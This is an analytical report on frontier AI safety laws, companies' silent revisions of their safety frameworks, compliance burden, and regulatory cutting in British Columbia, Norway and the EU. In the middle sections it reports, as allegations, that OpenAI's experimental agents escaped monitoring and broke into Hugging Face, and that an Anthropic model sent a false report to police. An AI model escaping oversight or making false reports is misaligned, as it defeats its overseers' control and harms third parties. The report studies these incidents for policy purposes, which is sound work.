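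SB 53 may not have required much new writing about individual models either. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that a developer can meet the transparency duty with the system cards (reports on a model's abilities, risks and tests) it already publishes, if they contain the required information. Developers send their internal-use risk assessments to a state agency, so outside raters can't score them.

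OpenAI keeps its legal framework separate from its Preparedness Framework, its voluntary policy on severe risks. Anthropic likewise keeps a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. This separation may be sensible, since engineers can revise the voluntary policy without breaking a legal promise. But it also makes it easier for a company to treat legal compliance as a formality, because it can base its release decisions on the voluntary policy.

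### Did the frameworks change once the law applied?

SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks, commitment by commitment, and checked whether each company's own account of the revision identified each change. Zhu counted a change as disclosed only if the account made clear what had changed and in which direction.

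By this strict standard, companies failed to disclose 60 per cent of material changes in revisions before 1 January 2026 and 67 per cent in revisions after that date. The table breaks these totals down by company but omits xAI because it published no accounts of its revisions.

| Company | Undisclosed changes before 2026 | Undisclosed changes in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 56% | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 48% |
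| OpenAI | 57% | No revision compared |
| Meta | No revision compared | 67% |
| Microsoft | No revision compared | 86% |
| Naver | No revision compared | 71% |
| **All** | **60%** | **67%** |

Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both periods, and their rates moved in opposite directions. Their combined rate barely changed, from 61 to 63 per cent, so the overall rise comes mostly from different companies revising their frameworks in 2026. Zhu draws no causal conclusion from so few revisions.

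Zhu also finds that 75 per cent of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined a threshold partly as AI research progressing twice as fast as in 2020–2024. It replaced this with a comparison to "historical rates" and said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. But the 75 per cent figure leaves out 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's latest revision. If additions count as changes, weakened commitments make up slightly less than half of all changes.

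These figures also depend on one researcher's coding rules. Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and no second person coded the documents independently. The models agreed well on whether a commitment had changed but less well on whether the company had fully announced it.

A company can meet the duty to explain a revision without telling readers much. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) ends with a change log, but Zhu counted only six items in Microsoft's account, compared with 21 material changes. Zhu proposes that the law require a list of every material change and its direction. This requirement would add to a count of duties, although Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most of its revisions.

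### Alleged breaches

In the most detailed public allegation under SB 53, the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, says OpenAI broke the law at least three times by releasing models without publishing the assessments its framework calls for. The framework describes three risk tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, which includes a model evading its developer. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI published no tiers for two versions of GPT-5.6 or for GPT-6 Astra.

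OpenAI told Forlini that it is "confident" in its compliance. It had published evaluations of these models under its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project replied that the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of loss of control.

OpenAI's legal framework is ambiguous about which risk estimates the company has promised. OpenAI writes that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", so a lawyer could argue that it never promised a tier for every model. But OpenAI also says in the framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks, so a reader could reasonably expect to see some result.

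This omission may stem from OpenAI's two overlapping frameworks. If OpenAI's staff rate models under the policy they normally use, they may leave out categories that exist only in the legal document. OpenAI created that overlap itself, and merging state laws wouldn't remove it. Lack of time is a weak explanation, because a company that has done the assessment and written a long system card can add a number from one to three with little effort.

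Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026), a post on an anonymous blog, describes an earlier Midas Project allegation that OpenAI released a model it had rated "high" for cyber risk without the safeguards its own policy required. This would be more serious than a missing rating, because a safeguard can prevent harm directly. Neither allegation is a finding by a court or regulator.

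### What OpenAI's framework said before the break-in

OpenAI's framework had identified the general danger two months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. But most of the tests it describes take place before a model's release, and it covers models used inside the company only "in some cases". The agents were running on experimental models that OpenAI was still testing, and the framework was least specific about that stage.

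California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public of constant oversight but missed or ignored signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. The framework describes continuous monitoring of the environments that hold the company's frontier models. If the allegations are true, either the monitoring failed or it didn't cover the test environment.

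None of this shows that compliance work caused the break-in. The state blames OpenAI's decision to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. But the complaint isn't evidence against the compliance explanation either, because a plaintiff has no reason to suggest that the defendant's staff were busy with paperwork. Testing that explanation would require knowing how the monitoring staff spent those weeks and what they would have done with fewer filings to prepare.

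Similar incidents at other companies don't settle the question. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed for four advocacy groups against five AI companies, lists several, including a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. A weakness common to current AI agents could explain the pattern, but so could regulatory load, since the companies face many of the same laws.

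### Why can't researchers isolate the effect of load yet?

There are very few companies to study. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53's rules for large frontier developers cover five to eight companies. Most of them also sell in Europe and will be subject to the New York and Illinois laws, so they face nearly the same set of rules. Researchers may therefore be unable to find similar frontier developers that are subject to different numbers of laws and compare them.

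Several European and Californian duties also took effect between August 2025 and September 2026. If a company changed its testing in autumn 2026, any of these duties could be the reason, as could the Hugging Face break-in, the lawsuits that followed, or a rival's new model.

Competition also makes a law's effects harder to measure, because companies respond to each other. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released. If a new law led one company to loosen its safeguards, its rivals might follow, including those the law doesn't cover. Comparing covered and uncovered companies would then show little difference, even though the law had affected both.

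### A test that could begin in January 2027

The New York and Illinois laws both take effect at the start of 2027, so researchers can't separate their effects in the first year. But for a company that already complies with SB 53, both laws mostly repeat existing duties until Illinois adds an independent audit in 2028. Researchers can therefore study the effect of mostly redundant paperwork before they study the effect of outside scrutiny. If redundant rules crowd out safety work, testing should fall in 2027. If audits lead to real improvements, companies should fix more faults in 2028.

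The basic calculation compares changes over time:

Effect of the laws = change at covered companies − change at comparison companies

The comparison group would be developers that train models above or near 10²⁶ operations but earn less than $500 million a year. If testing time per release fell by 15 per cent at the covered companies and by 5 per cent at the others, the estimated effect would be a fall of 10 percentage points. A company whose revenue later passes $500 million would provide an extra test, because its duties would increase on a different date from everyone else's.

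Researchers should choose the outcome measures before they see any data.

| Measure | Where the data would come from | What would suggest crowding out |
|---|---|---|
| Safety team's hours on filings | Time records | A rise |
| Safety team's hours on tests | Time records | A fall |
| Serious faults fixed before release | The company's internal fault log | A smaller share |
| Releases delayed, restricted or cancelled | Dated release decisions | Fewer, with no fall in serious faults |
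| Dangerous behaviour in a secret set of tests | An outside laboratory | More, among models of similar ability |

The hours spent on filings come first because they show whether the load rose. In the earlier worked example, complying with the New York law took 760 hours a year if the company treated it separately, but only about 20 if it reused its Californian documents. If companies reuse their documents, finding that testing didn't change wouldn't show how a heavy load affects it.

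The secret tests matter most, since they don't depend on the company's own records. Researchers could also score the filings, but those scores are less reliable. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) contains legal experts' ratings of how well 120 fictional technical documents complied with the EU's AI Act. The experts' agreement was only moderate, at 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The best of the ten language models tested, now an old one, came within one point of the median expert on a five-point scale for all but seven documents. Some of the other models were too lenient. Several coders should therefore rate each filing without knowing its date, and at least some of them should be human.

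Choosing a baseline is hard because companies may have begun preparing when Illinois passed its law in July 2026, the same month as the Hugging Face break-in. A baseline from before July avoids both events but leaves out any extra testing that companies started in response to the break-in. Researchers could report results with both an early and a late baseline. Companies would need to preserve their time records and fault logs now, because the laws take effect in less than four weeks.

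Federal action could also make the comparison unreliable. If a state accepts an equivalent federal rule, each developer may choose which to follow, according to Morrison Foerster. The developers that switched would probably be those that expected to save the most work, so they would no longer be comparable with the rest.

#### What a small sample can detect

Even a well-run study of this kind could detect only a very large effect. Suppose it compares six covered companies with four others, and that changes in testing time typically vary by 30 percentage points between companies for reasons unrelated to the laws. The margin of error on the estimated effect would be about 45 points either way. The study couldn't distinguish a 20% cut in testing caused by the laws, which would be a serious loss, from chance. Counting each model release as a separate observation wouldn't help much, because the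 same team, budget and managers affect every release at a company.

The margin of error does not account for differences between the two groups. The covered companies would be some of the largest in the world and the others much smaller, so their testing might have changed differently even without a new law. A published result should therefore include every company's figures, and readers should give more weight to a change that appears at nearly all the covered companies than to a change in the average, which one company could have caused.

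A company could answer a narrower question more clearly by running an internal experiment. Suppose a developer plans 40 model releases and major updates over two years. For each one, it could toss a coin to decide whether its safety testers or a separate compliance team would write the regulatory filings. The rules would be the same in both cases, and only the testers' workload would differ. The company could then compare the two groups by hours of testing per release, serious faults the testers found and faults the company fixed.

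This experiment would test the central claim about crowding out with about 20 releases in each group, all from the same company. The compliance team would still have to ask the testers for information, so the experiment would probably understate the effect of the paperwork. It also couldn't show whether the company would have paid for the testing without the law. A company that lobbies for fewer rules would have a stake in the result, so an outside group should do the coin tosses and publish the findings whatever they are.

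## What happens when governments cut or align rules?

Cutting rules provides another test of whether a heavy regulatory load harms safety. If it does, reducing the load without weakening protection should lead to fewer accidents. Several governments have set targets for cutting rules, but British Columbia, the best-known case, measured its cuts much more carefully than it measured accidents. Aligning rules, so that one report satisfies several authorities, is a cleaner test because it can remove paperwork without removing a safeguard.

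### British Columbia's regulatory budget

A regulatory budget limits the total amount of regulation, measured in rules, hours or money. British Columbia has had one since 2001, when a new government promised to cut the regulatory burden by a third in three years. According to *Cutting Red Tape in Canada* (Jones, 2015), the minister in charge decided against counting regulations because a single regulation could contain thousands of requirements. The province had only about 2,200 regulations, but the nine under its workplace safety law contained 35,308 requirements.

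The minister counted requirements instead. A requirement is any step somebody must take, or any information they must provide, to get a service, do business or meet a legal duty. Writing a name on a form and holding a compulsory safety committee meeting each count as one. Each ministry counted its own requirements and had to remove two for every one it added.

By 2004 the province had cut its requirements by 37 per cent, beating its target. It then switched to removing one requirement for each new one, but the total kept falling. Jones and McLaughlin put the total at 330,812 in 2001 and 167,635 in June 2020. Officials had first counted 382,139, then removed double counting. That correction is nearly half as large as the reduction the province had reported by March 2004, so even a simple count can contain large errors.

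Some of the old rules were easy to give up, such as those that set the size of televisions in restaurants and the number of par-four holes on golf courses. Officials cut more from guidance and forms than from laws, and Jones and McLaughlin think this is because a form is easier to change. The share of requirements found in guidance fell from 53 to 43 per cent by 2007. If the total was then still 37 per cent below its 2001 level, requirements in guidance had fallen by about half and those in statutes by only about 15 per cent.

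The cuts varied widely between public bodies, as these figures from a May 2004 progress report show. They use the original, uncorrected baseline.

| Body | Requirements in 2001 | March 2004 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forests ministry | 17,088 | 8,536 | −50% |
| Workers Compensation Board | 35,308 | 24,702 | −30% |
| Environment ministry | 21,541 | 16,128 | −25% |
| Health services ministry | 10,758 | 10,214 | −5% |
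| Securities Commission | 21,316 | 22,517 | +6% |
| **Whole government** | **382,139** | **268,699** | **−30%** |

### Did safety suffer?

The Workers Compensation Board writes and enforces British Columbia's workplace safety rules, so the cuts included safety rules. The B.C. Ministry of Skills Development and Labour's *Related Initiatives and Planning Processes* (2005) reports that the board met the one-third target.

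Jones (2018), in *Lessons from the British Columbia Model of Regulatory Reform*, told the US Congress that British Columbia had halved its rules while keeping good health, safety and environmental outcomes. The evidence is that the province stayed first in rankings of Canadian provinces on health and environmental indicators from 2001 to 2011. These rankings are weak evidence about safety rules, because a population's health depends on much besides regulation, and a province can keep its rank while its results get worse if other provinces' results do too. Jones was an executive of the Canadian Federation of Independent Business, which had lobbied the province to keep its cap on rules.

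Forestry is the hardest case for this claim. The Office of the Auditor General of British Columbia's *Preventing Fatalities and Serious Injuries in B.C. Forests* (2008) found that an average of 22 forest workers died and another 92 were seriously injured each year between 1996 and 2006. The government was not vigorously enforcing its safety rules, and one-person companies working on public land were exempt from them. A 2004 forestry law required companies to address 11 objectives in their plans, none of which was worker safety. The auditors recommended more inspections and more rules, including compulsory safety planning and limits on working hours.

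The steelworkers' union pointed to deregulation in its response to the audit, according to The Safety Mag, a trade publication. The auditors' summary doesn't attribute the problem to the target for cutting requirements, and the problem predated that target. Annual deaths also varied too much for one year's count to show a trend, falling from 43 in 2005 to 13 in 2006.

In 2003 the premier also set a safety target, asking a task force to halve forestry deaths and serious injuries within three years. But the auditors found that nobody could calculate true injury rates, because the province had no accurate data on how much forestry work people did. Meanwhile, the government published the number of regulatory requirements in every ministry each quarter.

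Researchers could still use the uneven cuts to check whether injury rates changed more in industries that lost many requirements than in those that lost few, and compare both with the same industries in other provinces. They would have to separate the effects of the cuts from those of changes in enforcement, which the auditors considered a serious weakness. The province also cut income tax rates by 25 per cent at the start of the reforms, which makes it hard to test the claim, cited by Jones and McLaughlin, that the regulatory cuts added a percentage point to annual growth.

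### How officials can game a count

A count accurate enough for research may become inaccurate once officials have to reduce it. They can meet the target by making whichever changes are easiest, as these invented examples show.

| Change | Effect on British Columbia's count | Effect in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Delete two boxes from a form | −2 | Saves a few seconds |
| Require a report every month instead of every year | 0 | Twelve times as many reports |
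| Abolish a compulsory safety meeting | −1 | Saves hours but removes a safeguard |
| Replace ten specific safety duties with one general duty | −9 | Each company has to work out the details |
| Leave a duty to a body outside the count | −1 | None |

An official who wants to add one safety duty under a two-for-one rule could therefore comply by deleting two boxes from a form. The published figures don't show how often officials did this. Jones notes that the province's count doesn't reflect how often people have to meet each requirement and leaves out some independent bodies that can impose rules on businesses.

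Manitoba closed some of these loopholes. It counts a form that people file four times a year as four requirements, and it includes more public bodies. For a time, officials also had to show that the two requirements they removed were at least twice as burdensome as the one they added. Manitoba's corrected baseline was 962,586 requirements, nearly three times British Columbia's, and the total had fallen by only about 9 per cent by March 2020.

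A regulatory budget measured in money is harder to game by deleting trivial requirements, but it usually covers less. The US government adopted a two-for-one rule in 2017 and measured costs instead of requirements. Jones and McLaughlin cite an estimate that the rule covered about 1 per cent of regulations a year. It ended when the presidency changed in 2021.

Jones and McLaughlin also compared 62 national, state and provincial governments. The number of binding words fell by an average of 1.79 per cent a year under a regulatory budget and rose by 1.56 per cent without one. They call the comparison cursory, and governments that adopt a budget probably want fewer rules anyway. Even a convincing comparison would show only that officials can reduce the number of binding words when required to.

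### Looser rules and more paperwork in Norway

Replacing specific duties with a general one shortens the rulebook, but companies may write the missing rules themselves. In *How deregulation can become overregulation*, Størkersen, Thorvaldsen and colleagues (2020) studied this in Norwegian fish farming and coastal shipping, where safety law sets goals and requires each company to design its own system for meeting them. They drew on 2017 interviews with 35 people at seven salmon companies and ten ship's officers from six shipping companies.

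Interviewees described large internal rulebooks that few people read. One ship's officer recalled replacing a few simple sheets with 23 binders. The study traces this growth to three causes:

- Practical work is hard to check from an office, so companies turn it into standard procedures and signed forms.
- Managers fear blame after an accident. One fish farm manager said that the company needs a procedure for every task, because somebody "gets hung" if there isn't one.
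- Companies want a system that auditors will approve. Shipping companies often buy ready-made ones, sometimes written for larger and more complex ships, and the cheapest way to settle an auditor's complaint is to add another procedure.

Many of the demands on fish farms came from private certifiers and insurers, which audited the farms more often than the state did and required extra procedures and training. Repealing government rules would leave those audits in place.

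The study is good evidence that short laws can lead companies to write long manuals, but it can't show how common this is. The researchers used only the interviewees' comments on excessive rules and warn that this makes the material "negatively skewed". One company had a simple system that its staff liked, and some interviewees thought the requirements made them safer. The study doesn't compare accident rates or include companies under more detailed laws. It's also debatable whether this was deregulation, since the laws of the late 1990s made safety management systems compulsory.

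AI developers face similar conditions, since their lawyers, customers and future auditors all have reasons to ask for more documents than California's SB 53 requires. Repealing the law might therefore remove only a few hundred hours of filing work.

### Letting one report count for another

The clauses in the three state frontier laws that accept equivalent federal rules reduce repeated work without removing the duty itself. As Morrison Foerster explains, the process has three steps:

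1. A state agency identifies a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is "substantially equivalent" to the state requirement or stricter.
2. A developer files a declaration that it will follow the federal standard instead.
3. The state treats the developer as compliant for as long as it meets that standard. If it breaks the federal standard, it also breaks state law.

The states therefore keep their power to punish violations, which they could lose if Congress displaced their laws. Morrison Foerster adds that the clauses may make courts less likely to find that a future federal law has implicitly displaced the state laws.

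The phrase "substantially equivalent" gives officials a lot of discretion. Suppose a federal rule required developers to report safety incidents within five days. That would be stricter than California's usual deadline of 15 days but looser than New York's 72 hours, so California could accept the rule while New York rejected it. Officials would also have to decide whether a federal rule with a shorter deadline but a narrower definition of an incident is equivalent overall.

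Even if all three states accepted the same federal rule, developers might save little time, because California and New York would let it replace only their incident-reporting requirements. In the earlier worked example, incident reports take 200 of the 1,600 hours the developer spends on those two laws, while safety frameworks and model descriptions take 1,120. The developer would also still have to write the federal reports. Illinois's broader clause could save more time. No equivalent federal rule exists yet, so nobody has data on how developers would use the time saved.

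### The EU's simplification package

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, the GDPR, the Data Act and the rules on cookies. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports a claimed saving of €5 billion by 2029. The AI Act part became law in July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems.

The part on data, privacy and incident reports is still under negotiation. The member states agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They would keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and make it easier to train AI on such data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The European Parliament also has to agree, and its political camps were reported to be still far apart in early October (Ströbele Romero, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über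 Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, 2026).

Jones and McLaughlin's complaint about Canada's federal budget also applies to the €5 billion saving. Without an estimate of what businesses spend in total, nobody can tell whether the saving is large. The figure also covers businesses of every kind, so we can learn little from it about frontier developers, and it doesn't subtract the value of any protection that people lose.

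Critics think this loss is considerable. Ströbele Romero reports that campaign groups call the AI training provision a "blanket permission". Turki, in *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), describes a European Trade Union Institute study which concludes that the package would weaken workers' data rights, and notes that the Commission proposed it without a full impact assessment. The institute has an interest in strong workers' rights, and the Commission has an interest in a large saving. The technologist Berjon's *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* (2026) finds that a few provisions would simplify the rules but more would work against the package's aims. The Irish minister Helen McEntee, however, says that the Council's version keeps "high standards for data privacy", as quoted in The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*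 (2026).

The package combines changes that affect protection very differently. If a company could file one incident report instead of several, the authorities could still learn everything they learn today. A wider permission to train on personal data removes a limit on what companies may do, and postponing the high-risk rules delays both the paperwork and the safeguards. A study that found no harm from merging reports would therefore not show whether the other two changes cause harm.

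The number of hours a rule change saves is a poor guide to whether the change is harmless. In the worked example, answering people's requests about their data takes 5,000 of the developer's 16,300 hours, more than any other duty. A law that let companies refuse more of these requests would save far more time than merging reports, but Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights at work, according to Turki.

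### Could AI make compliance almost free?

Companies may not need governments to cut or align rules if AI can do the paperwork. In *Toward Compliance Zero*, the law professor Ohm (2025) argues that automation will bring the cost of compliance so close to zero that it will stop being a serious objection to new rules. Ohm reviews the AI Act and finds that most of its duties involve reading, summarising and writing, which language models do well.

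Ohm's definition of compliance cost covers only paperwork and the judgement that goes into it, not changes to a company's products or behaviour. In the worked example, the developer would still spend 3,000 hours attacking its own models and up to 4,000 securing its data and models, even with automation. That would be good for safety, because automation would mostly replace work that doesn't reduce risk.

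If a model wrote every draft and the safety team's testers needed only a tenth of their current paperwork hours to supply facts and correct mistakes, paperwork would fall from 18 per cent of their working time to below 2 per cent. Ohm accepts that some work would remain, because vague rules are hard to automate and some laws require people to consult each other. Lawmakers might also write more complicated rules once they think compliance is free.

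#### What the benchmark shows

AIReg-Bench gives Ohm some support. The best model it tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.86 for agreement with the median legal expert, where 1 is perfect. Current models would probably do better.

The most lenient model, o3 mini, rated 54 per cent of the documents as more compliant than the median expert did, and only 2 per cent as less compliant. When Marino and colleagues told another model to be harsh, it became less lenient but agreed less with the experts on the other measures. A company that checks its own compliance could choose a lenient model.

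*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* proposes one program that inspects an AI system for violations and another that repairs them. It explains that leniency is the more dangerous error because the repairs never start if the first program wrongly passes a system. The inspection also needs complete and current information, and verifying information from outside suppliers without direct access to their data remains unsolved.

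#### Cheap documents and box-checking

The benchmark also provides evidence for the main objection to automated compliance, that easily generated documents make box-checking easier. Companies rarely publish their technical documents, so Marino and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini, a small and inexpensive model, write the 120 fictional ones they used to test models. Legal experts rated each document's realism, and the median score was four out of five.

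A company could use the same method to describe tests it never ran. Even a model that judged documents as well as the best lawyer would miss this, because the benchmark measures whether a description meets the law, not whether it is true. Automation could also produce a system in which one model writes the reports and another approves them. Størkersen and colleagues use the term "audit loops" for a similar problem, in which people do tasks mainly so that auditors can check them, and the checks gradually stop reflecting the real risks.

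This doesn't make automation bad for safety, because honest companies would spend less time on forms and dishonest ones could already pay a consultant to write a misleading report. But automation makes both compliance and deception easier, so regulators would have less reason to trust a polished document. They would need evidence that is harder to produce by writing alone, such as raw test logs, interviews with testers and tests of their own.

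Saving time doesn't guarantee more testing either. In surveys reported by Jones, small-business owners in Canada and the United States said how they would use savings from cheaper regulation. Expansion and new equipment came first in both countries. Safety wasn't among the listed options, and a frontier developer might choose differently.
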